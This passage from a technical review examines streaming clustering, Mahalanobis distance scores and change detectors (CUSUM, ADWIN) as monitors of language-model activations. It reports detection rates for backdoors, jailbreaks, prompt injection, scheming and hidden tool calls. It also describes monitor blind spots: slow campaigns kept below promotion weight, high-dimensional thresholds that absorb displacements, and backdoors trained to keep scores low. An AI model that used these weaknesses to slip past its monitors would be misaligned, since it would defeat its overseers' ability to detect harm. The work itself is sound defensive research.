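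Decay can also keep a slow-growing group from being promoted. Suppose λ is 0.1 per day, which gives a half-life of 10 days, and promotion requires a weight of 20. A group that gets two similar requests a day reaches that weight on the sixteenth day, but one that gets a single request a day never does, because its weight cannot exceed 1/(1 − 2^(−0.1)), or about 14.9. DenStream also deletes outlier micro-clusters that grow too slowly. A slow campaign could therefore raise separate alarms for months without the monitor reporting a group. Saving the summaries of deleted outliers, much as BIRCH sets aside its small groups, would let the operator search for slow patterns later.

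### Waiting before deciding

A single distant point could be an outlier or the first member of a new group, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that an algorithm cannot distinguish the two until more points arrive. *MINAS* (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, 2015) builds this delay into its design.

MINAS starts from labelled data. It clusters each known class separately and stores the resulting micro-clusters as N, LS, SS and the time of the last arrival. If a new point fits a micro-cluster, MINAS assigns it to that micro-cluster's class; otherwise it marks the point as unknown and puts it in a short-term memory. Once the memory holds enough points, MINAS clusters them and discards groups that are too small or too loose. It checks for looseness with a version of the silhouette coefficient, which compares the distances within a group with the distance to its neighbours.

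MINAS then labels each remaining group as an extension of a known class or a novelty pattern, depending on how far it lies from the existing micro-clusters, and adds it to the model. It also removes old points from the short-term memory and keeps a separate store of inactive patterns so that it can recognise them if they return.

Clustering the unknown points together makes their order of arrival less important than in CluStream, but the operator has to store the activations of unusual requests for a while, and a group cannot be detected until the next round of clustering. The distinction between an extension and a novelty pattern could help reviewers decide what to look at first. A slightly different kind of file-handling script is probably less urgent than a group far from everything known, though an attacker may deliberately stay close to normal traffic. MINAS can update its model without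 outside feedback, which is convenient for data mining but risky in a safety monitor.

### What the settings do and where they fail

Every algorithm here has settings that the operator must choose without knowing what future harm will look like.

| Setting | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| k, the number of centres in online k-means | Unrelated requests share a centre | Ordinary topics split into small, unreliable groups |
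| T in BIRCH or ε in DenStream, the largest size of a group | Broad topics break into fragments | Odd requests disappear into normal groups |
| t in CluStream, the boundary in multiples of the radius | Many ordinary requests start new groups | Odd requests join old groups |
| The number of micro-clusters in CluStream | Frequent merging blurs different topics together | Finding the nearest one takes longer |
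| λ in DenStream, the speed of forgetting | Outdated traffic still counts as normal | Seasonal traffic looks new each time it returns |
| The weight needed for promotion in DenStream | A few repeats make a group normal | New harmless groups keep raising alarms |
| The number of unknown points that MINAS collects before clustering | Small groups form by chance | New groups come to light late |

Aggarwal and colleagues found that clustering quality levelled off when the number of micro-clusters reached about ten times the number of natural clusters in the data. This helps only if the operator knows the number of natural clusters, which nobody knows for the activations of a general-purpose assistant.

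Settings that work in low dimensions can fail badly in high ones. One example is CluStream's t = 2, which lets a group absorb points within twice its radius. Suppose a group has d independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Its radius is √d, and an ordinary point lies about that far from the centre. If an odd point is displaced by a further δ in one direction, its squared distance from the centre is about d + δ². It falls outside twice the radius only if d + δ² exceeds 4d, which means δ must exceed √(3d). That threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations in two dimensions but 111 in 4,096 dimensions, where the monitor would absorb almost anything.

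A lower t would catch smaller displacements. In 4,096 dimensions, ordinary points lie about 64 ± 0.7 standard deviations from the centre, so t = 1.05 would exclude very few of them. It would still miss displacements of less than about 20 standard deviations in a single direction. With 16 effective dimensions, as in Mistral-7B, t = 2 would miss those of less than about 7.

The original tests don't settle the matter, because none came near 4,096 dimensions. BIRCH's synthetic data had two, and CluStream's real datasets had 34 and 56. CluStream's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from 55 seconds at 10 to 396 seconds at 80, so speed is a smaller worry than quality. Aggarwal, Han and colleagues, who also developed CluStream, wrote a year later in *A Framework for Projected Clustering of High Dimensional Data Streams* that high-dimensional data is inherently harder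 to cluster. Projected clustering gives each cluster its own subset of dimensions, usually those in which its members are most alike. But a monitor built this way would ignore an anomaly in any dimension that the nearest cluster leaves out.

Zubaroğlu and Atalay (2020) found in their review, *Data Stream Clustering*, that density-based algorithms such as DenStream can follow clusters of any shape but have trouble when densities differ. Suppose requests to rename files form a tight group with a radius of 0.3, while requests for fiction spread over a radius of 3. If ε is 0.5, the fiction group breaks into fragments, many of them too sparse for promotion, and harmless fiction requests keep triggering alarms. If ε is 3, a strange request 2 units from the file-renaming group can join it unnoticed.

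CluStream handles this better at first, because each micro-cluster has a boundary based on its own radius. But when it runs out of space, it merges the two closest micro-clusters. These will often be in the densest part of the traffic, where the operator may most want fine distinctions. Zubaroğlu and Atalay add that algorithms like CluStream find only roughly spherical clusters. They describe grid-based methods, which divide the space into cells, as fast but better suited to data with few dimensions.

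Published comparisons of clustering quality are a poor guide to detection performance. On the network data, CluStream's average sum of squared distances was at one point almost 100,000 times smaller than that of STREAM, an older algorithm that clusters the entire history at once. The smaller sum shows that CluStream's centres were closer to recent points, but it doesn't measure recall or the false positive rate for attacks. Attributes with large values, such as byte counts, can also dominate the sum.

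Sensitivity to arrival order is the hardest of these weaknesses to remove, because a live service can't control the order in which requests arrive. An operator can measure the effect by replaying a day of test traffic in 20 random orders and comparing the alarms. If the same request raises an alarm in some orders but not others, its score depends partly on arrival order. Holding requests for a few minutes and shuffling them before the update would reduce the effect of short bursts, but not of patterns that last for days.

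### Monitors built on image classifiers

The closest precedent for clustering hidden-layer values to monitor a network comes from small image classifiers. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) wanted to detect images of a kind the network had never learned. They ran the training images through the network, recorded the values at layers near the output, and used k-means to divide each class into clusters. They then drew a box around each cluster, running from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron in that cluster. The monitor raised a warning if a new image's values fell outside all the boxes for the class the network predicted.

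A box stores only a minimum and a maximum for each neuron, and a new point can only widen it. Henzinger and colleagues note that an online algorithm could replace k-means, which would make the whole construction incremental. Their monitor checked an image in less than a millisecond, even with several layers. They also tried balls instead of boxes, but balls were too coarse because different neurons have activations on different scales. This agrees with the earlier warnings about raw Euclidean distance.

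Henzinger and colleagues' results show that the boxes depend on having enough normal data. When they also fitted the boxes to test images from the known classes, false warnings disappeared, while detection of new classes often barely changed. They intended this as a best case, because the monitor had already processed the harmless images it was tested on. For a set of traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

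The data requirement grows quickly with the number of neurons. If a box is fitted to m points, a new point from the same distribution has a 2/(m + 1) chance of falling outside it in any one coordinate. With 5,000 points, about 1.6% of harmless points fall outside the box if there are 40 independent coordinates, and about 81% if there are 4,096. Correlations between activations would lower that figure, but an operator could not apply the method unchanged to a language model's residual stream.

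The boxes stayed fixed after training, but *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) presents a version of the monitor that changes during operation, with a person in the loop. It measures a distance instead of only checking whether the new values fall inside a box. For each neuron, the monitor divides the gap between the new value and the cluster's centre by the cluster's half-width. The largest result is the distance to that cluster, and the monitor keeps the smallest distance over all clusters of the predicted class. It raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1.

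When an image's distance exceeds the threshold, a person supplies the correct label. The alarm counts as false if the network had already given that label. Once the share of correct alarms drops below 90%, the monitor recalculates its centres and raises the threshold for that class. The new threshold is d* + (d − d*) × s*/s, where d* is the old threshold, d is the flagged distance, s is the number of labelled samples of the class and s* is the target number. For example, if the old threshold is 1, the flagged distance is 1.6 and the class has twice the target number of samples, the new threshold is 1.3. If the person instead names a class that the network wasn't trained to recognise, the monitor collects examples until it has enough to retrain a copy of the network and add clusters for the new class.

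Lukina and colleagues tested this on five datasets. The network was initially trained on about half the classes in each, and the person could label a number of images equal to 5% of the dataset, or 10% for EMNIST. The table gives the precision of three kinds of monitor. The confidence monitor raises an alarm when the network gives its answer a probability below 0.9.

| Dataset | Classes known at start | Adaptive distance | Fixed boxes | Network's confidence |
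|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 of 10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5 of 10 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 22 of 43 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| EMNIST (letters and digits) | 24 of 47 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The adaptive monitor had the highest precision on four of the five datasets. It also requested fewer labels over time, which gave it fewer chances to find new classes. On EMNIST it learned at most 42 of the 47 classes, while the other monitors, including one that raised alarms at random, learned all 47 in their best runs. A language-model monitor could also miss something new as its alarms become less frequent, and no one would notice because fewer alarms look like improvement.

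These experiments are easier than live monitoring of a language model. An image classifier assigns each input to one of a few dozen classes, and that class determines which clusters the monitor compares the input with. The largest layer in these tests had only 256 neurons. New classes were also so common that random alarms on MNIST were correct 48% of the time. Lukina and colleagues left the study of streams with few novel inputs to future work.

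The active monitor's treatment of new groups is still the part most worth copying. It adds a class only after a person has looked at examples and named it, whereas DenStream promotes a group once it has enough weight, and MINAS can add one because it is large and compact. At the same 5% labelling rate, though, a service with a million requests a day would need people to label 50,000 of them daily, so an operator would have to ask about whole groups instead of single requests.

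## Scoring a single request by its distance from normal

With any clustering algorithm, the monitor needs a rule that gives each new activation a score, low for ordinary requests and high for unusual ones. The coding assistant example at the start used the plain distance to the nearest centre. Most detectors tested on language models use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from an average in units of the data's spread in each direction. These detectors usually compare every request with one average, so they act as clusterers with a single cluster. Their test results, along with Chen and colleagues' k-means results, are the closest evidence on how well a clusterer would catch individual harmful requests.

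### The score for one cluster and for many

Suppose the monitor describes normal activations with one Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Gaussian has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each coordinate and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new activation x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If two coordinates have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The points (2,2) and (2,−2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.83 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is about 2.1 for (2,2), which follows the pattern, and about 8.9 for (2,−2), which breaks it.

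A monitor with k clusters calculates this distance for each cluster, using that cluster's own mean and covariance, and keeps the smallest:

s(x) = min(D₁(x), D₂(x), …, Dₖ(x))

With k = 1, this is the single-Gaussian score. Extra clusters matter when normal traffic has gaps, as in the earlier example of points at −1 and +1. If half the requests lie around −10 and half around +10, each half with a standard deviation of 1, a request at 0 scores 0 with a single Gaussian but 10 with two clusters.

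Taking the minimum can also hide odd requests, because dividing by a wide cluster's large standard deviation makes distances small. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.3 for a file-renaming cluster and 3 for a fiction cluster. A request 2 units from the file-renaming centre and 6 units from the fiction centre scores 6.7 for file-renaming and 2 for fiction, so the monitor would treat it as fairly ordinary fiction.

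As with plain distances, a shift in one direction is easy to miss among 4,096 coordinates. An ordinary request scores about 64, so the operator has to set the threshold from measured scores. The score works better when an anomaly lies in a direction where normal traffic barely varies. If the standard deviation there is 0.05, a shift of 1 unit is 20 standard deviations and raises the score to about 67.

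### Estimating the spread

A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the monitor can't invert it unless the cluster contains more than 4,096 activations. Even a much larger cluster can give misleading distances. Suppose activations are normally distributed and the monitor estimates the covariance from 20,412 requests, the size of the photo-renaming cluster. Those requests have distances of about 64, but new requests from the same distribution have distances of about 72, because the estimate also fits accidental patterns in the original requests. A threshold set just above the original requests' distances would flag almost every new request, so the operator has to set the threshold using requests that were left out of the estimate.

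A diagonal covariance ignores correlations and keeps only the variance of each coordinate. Micro-clusters with separate totals for each coordinate already provide these variances, and a few hundred activations are enough to estimate them reasonably well. The disadvantage is that (2,2) and (2,−2) in the example above would both score 2.83.

Shrinkage is a compromise that mixes the full matrix with a simpler one:

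Σ_shrunk = (1 − a)Σ + a·v·I

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and a is a number between 0 and 1, which the widely used Ledoit–Wolf method calculates from the data. If the requests in a small cluster do not vary in some direction, a monitor using the full covariance would score any later deviation in that direction as infinitely unusual. With a = 0.1 and v = 1, the monitor would use a variance of 0.1 instead, and a deviation of 1 unit would count as 3.2 standard deviations.

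A streaming monitor will have many small clusters, so it would probably need diagonal or shrunk covariances. It could also use one covariance for all clusters, estimated from each request's deviation from its own cluster's centre. This uses all the data but assumes that every kind of traffic spreads in the same way.

### Models trained to switch behaviour

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. These models are a useful test of the single-Gaussian score because the researchers knew which behaviour each prompt should produce. They fitted their detectors to the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter, with new names. A good detector had to flag only the change in behaviour, not the harmless changes in difficulty and name.

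The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, but performance varied widely between tasks. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC on Mistral was 0.909 for questions about city populations and 0.488, about the same as guessing, for judging sentiment. On Llama it was 0.932 for addition and 0.494 for populations. Llama failed to learn the switch on some datasets, which left nothing to detect. It did learn the switch for populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor on both.

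EleutherAI, which did this work, had reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob. With more names, the best of its detectors fitted only to normal data was the Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral. Restricting the distance to the top principal components lowered the AUROC to 0.796, which supports the earlier concern that PCA can discard directions that matter.

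Johnston and colleagues also tried more flexible descriptions of normal activations on Llama. One was a normalising flow, a network that learns to convert a complicated distribution into a simple one. They report an AUROC of 0.737 for the Mahalanobis distance on the flow's output, almost the same as the 0.741 for raw activations. Two scores based on sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.729 and 0.737. If the poor fit of a single Gaussian had been the main problem, at least one of these methods should have scored higher. The test isn't decisive, because the flow and the autoencoder were trained on the original Llama, not the fine-tuned versions.

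In a later update, EleutherAI found that results depended mainly on how far apart the model's activations were for the two behaviours. The group measured this as

S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / tr(Σ)

where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the activations. At S = 0.01, the two averages are only a tenth as far apart as a typical request is from the overall average. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well below 0.01 and that few did badly above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral, even where its behaviour clearly switched. An operator can't check S in advance, because calculating it requires labelled examples of the unusual behaviour. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

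Detectors did better when they could also use unlabelled test data, and a streaming monitor collects plenty of unlabelled traffic. One such method finds directions in which the new data varies more than the trusted data. Its AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. But anomalies were common in the test data and all came from the same switch in behaviour, so they could stand out as a group. Harmful requests in live traffic are likely to be rarer and more varied.

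### Unfamiliar failures and an unfamiliar language

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of failures in a setting closer to real monitoring, using a benchmark they call MOOD. They trained a guard model, a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The training data was about 85,000 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and they then measured how many of those failures the model caught.

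To add a distance score, they fitted one Gaussian to the guard's final-layer activations at the last token of the safe training conversations. The combined score was the guard's score plus λ times the Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, and set the threshold so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. Another version also included perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the text. The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B.

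| Failure | Guard alone | Guard and distance | Guard, distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
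| Average of the seven failures | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average including familiar conversations | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The distance raised recall on all seven failures, but more than 90% of the tool deception and insecure code still went undetected. Perplexity helped with flattery, where many words were unusual, but hurt on tool deception, where only a few tokens were surprising and averaging over the whole conversation diluted their effect.

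Feng and colleagues' other averages also include the familiar unsafe conversations. Adding the distance raised these averages by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points across all six models they tested. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard combined with both extra scores had an average recall of 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. The gain from adding the distance depended heavily on the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, it was 1.2 points at a 0.5% false positive rate and 12.2 points at 2%. At the 1% rate, the same comparison gives a recall of 43.1%, while the main results give 44.8%, so differences of a point or two between methods may not mean much.

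A clusterer would probably see smaller gains than these, because the activations came from a model already trained on labelled examples to separate safe from unsafe. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original pretrained model, again at the last token, adding the distance raised average recall only from 38.8% to 39.4%. They also never tested the distance alone, so their results are evidence that it can help a trained classifier, but don't show how much a monitor without labels would catch.

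To test whether harmless but unfamiliar input would be flagged, the researchers machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. A threshold that produced a 1% false positive rate on familiar conversations therefore did not work for a new language.

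When Feng and colleagues added just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Gaussian, the false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and average recall, again including the familiar unsafe conversations, stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for a monitor that learns from reviewed samples, but it may also make harmful Swahili requests harder to detect. A single Gaussian can accommodate a new language only by moving or widening. Suppose 50,000 activations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili shifts an activation by 100 units in that direction. Adding 20 Swahili activations raises the variance from 1 to about 5, because 20/50,000 × 100² = 4. The shift is then about 45 standard deviations instead of 100, whether the request is harmless or harmful. MOOD has no separate set of harmful Swahili conversations to test for this effect.

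### Scoring the changes between layers

A monitor can also apply the distance to the change from one layer to the next. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, did this at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their method has four steps:

1. For each layer ℓ, it subtracts the activation from the one at the next layer: δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.
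2. It calculates the diagonal Mahalanobis distance of that difference from its average over 200 harmless examples: s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.
3. It converts each s_ℓ to a standard score z_ℓ, so that all layers are on the same scale.
4. It combines the layers into one score, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)), where z̄ is the average over the harmless examples and P is the inverse of their Ledoit–Wolf covariance.

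This reduces the data the monitor needs. A model with 32 layers has 32 scores per request, so the covariance in the last step has 528 distinct entries instead of 8.4 million.

Min and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first was backdoors, harmful behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger in the prompt. Across 56 combinations of model, task and attack, the triggers worked almost every time without a defence. When the monitor blocked flagged prompts, average success fell to between 0.7% and 4.2%, depending on the model. These averages exclude two combinations in which the model also misbehaved on harmless prompts, and in which about 77% of attacks still succeeded.

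The monitor caught 92–100% of jailbreaks that told the model to act as an unrestricted AI, 65.5–99% of those ending in computer-optimised gibberish, and 62–100% of those based on softer role-play. It caught every prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the model has to process) written in ordinary text. When the injection was malicious code inside a programming question, detection ranged from 43% on Llama 3 to 100% on the largest Qwen model.

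These detection rates came with many false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 10%, but the averages for backdoors were 12.5–15.7%, and the rates reached 22% in the jailbreak tests and 19% in the injection tests. At 15%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would have 150,000 false alarms. They attribute the excess to the small number of examples. Their calibration may also have contributed. They left out each example in turn when fitting the covariance in step 4 but still included it in the averages and spreads in step 2, which would make its score slightly too low.

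The score detected odd wording more reliably than harmful meaning. On Llama 3, it detected 27% of plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak, with an AUROC of 0.647. A supervised classifier that used the same model's internal states reached 0.986, so those states contained information that the distance mostly missed. The gap was much smaller on the largest Qwen model, where the distance detected 92% of these requests. On questions designed to tempt models into common misconceptions, the distance performed close to chance, with an AUROC between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models.

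The monitor was harder to evade when it read all the layers. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the method and trained a backdoor on Llama 3 to keep the score low. Under the strongest version of this training, three attacks succeeded 4%, 16.5% and 76.5% of the time. Against a monitor that read only one layer, all three succeeded at least 90% of the time.

### Adding labelled references

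*TrajGuard* measures distance at each token of the reply, using two Gaussians instead of one. At each of eight layers, it fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and the other to 10,000 malicious ones. The score is the squared distance to the benign group minus the squared distance to the malicious group, so it rises as the reply moves towards the malicious group. *TrajGuard* smooths the score over several tokens. If the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three steps in a row, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop the reply.

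The subtraction can cancel harmless novelty. Suppose both groups have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 units apart. Switching to Swahili moves a harmless reply 50 units away from the benign centre, at a right angle to the line between the two centres. Its squared distances are 2,500 and 2,516, so its score is −16, the same as for a reply at the benign centre. A single-Gaussian score would rise from 0 to 50. But a new kind of harm in that direction would also score −16, so the subtraction removes much of the ability to detect unknown harms.

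Even with malicious references, distance alone was not precise enough to block replies. On Vicuna-7B, the false positive rate was 18.4% without the language model's check and about 1% with it. The experiments also support reading activations during the reply. At the end of the prompt, activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign requests, and for most attacks the system intervened 18 to 33 tokens into the reply.

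Labelled references can also help separate correct answers from wrong ones. In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. For each solution, they subtracted the activations at the start of the model's written reasoning from those at the end, then averaged the results separately for correct and incorrect solutions. A new solution gets the label of the nearer average. The labels define the two groups in advance, although the method's full name includes the word "clustering".

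On competition mathematics, the method correctly judged whether a solution was right about 78–85% of the time. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solved 45% of the 2024 problems, its accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 55% from always guessing "incorrect". A 4-billion-parameter model solved about 79% of the same problems, so the method's 81.1% accuracy was hardly better than always guessing "correct". Accuracy was only about 60% on questions from mixed subjects such as law, physics and finance. Correct and incorrect solutions also separated poorly in models trained mainly to imitate good solutions, so a score like this could work on one assistant and fail on another.

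Clusters found without labels have been less informative. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) gave models false claims backed by invented citations and applied k-means to the activations. The clusters showed no obvious pattern, although two had slightly higher rates of hallucination (false or nonsensical output). The researchers had even used the hallucination labels to choose the number of clusters. The result is weak evidence against clustering, however, because they pooled activations from different layers, and the clusters may mainly reflect which layer each activation came from.

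EleutherAI's plots avoid that problem by showing one layer at a time. At layer 1, activations from the population questions formed clear clusters, but these matched none of the group's labels, including true/false and normal/anomalous. By layer 16, normal and anomalous population questions had separated clearly, but normal and anomalous sentiment questions had not. A clusterer could therefore succeed or fail on the same model depending on the layer and the task.

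### Whether several clusters would beat one Gaussian

A single Gaussian probably describes a mix of email, fiction and code poorly, because it treats the gaps between them as normal. Min and colleagues found that general instruction examples were unsuitable as a reference for email or programming questions, and that each needed its own. Clustering might provide these references automatically, so that the monitor compares an email request with other email requests. It could also give Swahili requests their own cluster without widening the range that counts as normal for other requests.

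The local outlier factor comes closest to testing this idea. It compares the density of points around an activation with the density around that activation's neighbours. It resembles a clusterer with very many small clusters, except that it has to store every reference activation. On Mistral, Johnston and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.846 for this method and 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, the figures are 0.762 and 0.741. But EleutherAI's earlier update reports 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, which puts it ahead. The two methods tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets and layers, with a correlation of 0.97.

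The local method therefore made little difference on these tasks, but the tests may understate how much clusters could help. Johnston and colleagues fitted each detector to questions from a single dataset, most of which were probably similar in form. Such traffic has few gaps between groups of similar requests for extra clusters to reveal, while a general-purpose assistant's traffic probably has many.

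Using more clusters would still leave false alarms on new but harmless requests, and could increase them. The total variance of the traffic equals the average variance within clusters plus the variance between their centres, so a typical cluster is narrower than the single Gaussian. Relative to that smaller spread, a request outside every cluster looks more unusual, whether or not it is harmful. Chen and colleagues used several clusters and still had trouble with new harmless text. With 500 clusters, an attacker also has 500 kinds of ordinary request to imitate, and the smallest clusters will have the least reliable estimates of spread.

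Neither MOOD nor the work on quirky models compares one Gaussian with several clusters fitted to the same normal activations. Feng and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could test this by replacing the Gaussian with 10, 100 or 500 clusters, all with diagonal covariance. They would keep the false positive rate on familiar conversations at 1%, then measure recall on the seven failures and count false alarms on Swahili. To learn what a monitor can do without labels, they would also need to score the distance alone, using activations from an ordinary assistant instead of a guard model. If several clusters did better, they could then build the clusters one request at a time, in different random orders, and check whether the advantage remained.

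## Detecting change across many requests

A distance score measures one request at a time, so it can't detect a change when every request looks ordinary. Suppose 1% of the coding assistant's requests normally fall in a cluster about scanning networks. Out of 1,000 requests, the operator would expect about 10 in this cluster, with a standard deviation of about 3. If 30 arrive, each may lie close to the cluster's centre, but the count is more than six standard deviations above normal.

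Small changes in distance can be just as hard to see. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a stream whose average rose by a tenth of a standard deviation at item 500. The change was not visible in a plot of the individual values, but a running total of the evidence revealed it 60 items later. A lower alarm threshold would have revealed it sooner but also caused a false alarm at item 112.

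A change detector is a rule that signals when the distribution of a stream has shifted. A clusterer can supply it with the share of requests in each cluster, the average distance to the nearest centre, and the rate at which new clusters form.

### Adding up small deviations

The classic change detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each item x, it calculates

ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

where f₀(x) is the probability of x under the usual distribution and f₁(x) is its probability after the change that the operator wants to detect. CUSUM adds these values to a total that can't fall below zero:

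Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when the running sum reaches a threshold h. To detect the network-scanning cluster doubling from 1% to 2% of traffic, it adds log(0.02/0.01) = 0.693 for each request in the cluster and log(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102 for each request outside it. A typical 1,000 requests lower the sum by about 3.1 before the change and raise it by about 3.9 after. The sum is kept from falling below zero because months of normal traffic would otherwise build up a deficit that the new requests would have to cancel first.

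The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the mean number of items before a false alarm when nothing has changed. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a CUSUM with threshold h has an average run length of at least e^h. An operator who wants at most one false alarm per million requests on average can therefore set h = log(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

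CUSUM needs both distributions. Page–Hinkley, a close relative, needs only a running average x̄ₙ and a tolerance δ:

PHₙ = max(0, PHₙ₋₁ + xₙ − x̄ₙ − δ)

Suppose the distance to the nearest cluster has averaged 1.0 over a long period, δ is 0.05 and the alarm threshold is 50. If the average distance rises to 1.2, each request adds about 0.15 to the total and the alarm comes after about 330 requests. If the average rises only to 1.04, the total tends to stay near zero. The threshold has no simple relationship to the average run length, so the operator has to set it by running the detector on past traffic.

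### How dilution slows detection

For CUSUM, a standard approximation gives the average number of items between a change and the alarm:

delay ≈ log(average run length) / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average value of ℓ(x) after the change. It measures how much evidence each new item provides. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits the statistician Gary Lorden with proving in 1971 that no detector can do much better when the average run length is large.

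For a cluster whose share goes from p to q, each request either falls in the cluster or doesn't, so

D = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

When the share doubles from 1% to 2%, D is 0.0039, and the delay is 13.8/0.0039, or about 3,500 requests. When it doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, D is 0.0000386 and the delay is about 360,000 requests. The table adds two cases. All the cases use an average run length of one million requests and a service that receives a million requests a day.

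| Cluster's share of traffic | Requests before the alarm | Time | Extra requests in the cluster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 3,500 | 5 minutes | 35 |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 360,000 | 9 hours | 36 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 9,800 | 14 minutes | 9 |
| 10% to 10.01% | 250 million | 8 months | 25,000 |

In the first two rows, the alarm comes after about 36 extra requests, however rare the cluster was. That is early enough to interrupt an attacker who needs thousands of requests, but not one who needs only ten. The last row adds the same amount of traffic as the second, but to a cluster that already receives 10% of requests. Detection would take about 700 times as long, and the monitor would raise roughly 250 false alarms in that time. Change detection therefore works best when harmful requests fall in a small cluster of their own.

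This favours many small clusters, and watching them all adds only moderately to the detection delay. If each of 500 clusters has its own CUSUM with an average run length of one million, together they can raise up to 500 false alarms per million requests. To bring the combined rate back to one per million, each CUSUM needs an average run length of 500 million. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length, it rises by only 45%, to about 5,100 requests in the first row.

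The figures also apply only if the operator guessed the size of the change correctly. A CUSUM designed for a doubling from 1% to 2% drifts downwards if the share rises only to 1.4%, so it will raise an alarm only by chance. If the share rises to 1.5%, the delay is about 35,000 requests, compared with 13,000 for a CUSUM designed for that change. The operator can run several CUSUMs designed for different sizes of change, but this requires slightly higher thresholds.

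### Comparing recent traffic with older traffic

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, which doesn't require the operator to guess the size or timescale of the change. It keeps a window of recent values and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a cutoff, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the stream is stable and shrinks after a change. For values between 0 and 1, the basic cutoff is

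ε = √(log(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

The two parts contain n₀ and n₁ values, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false signal at each step.

Suppose the network-scanning cluster receives 1% of the first million requests, its share then doubles to 2%, and δ is one in a million. The basic cutoff takes about 170,000 new requests to fall to 0.01, the size of the change, because it allows for the largest variance that values between 0 and 1 can have. Membership of a rare cluster varies much less, and a common version that uses the measured variance needs only about 9,000 requests. CUSUM needed 3,500, but it was set up in advance to look for this change.

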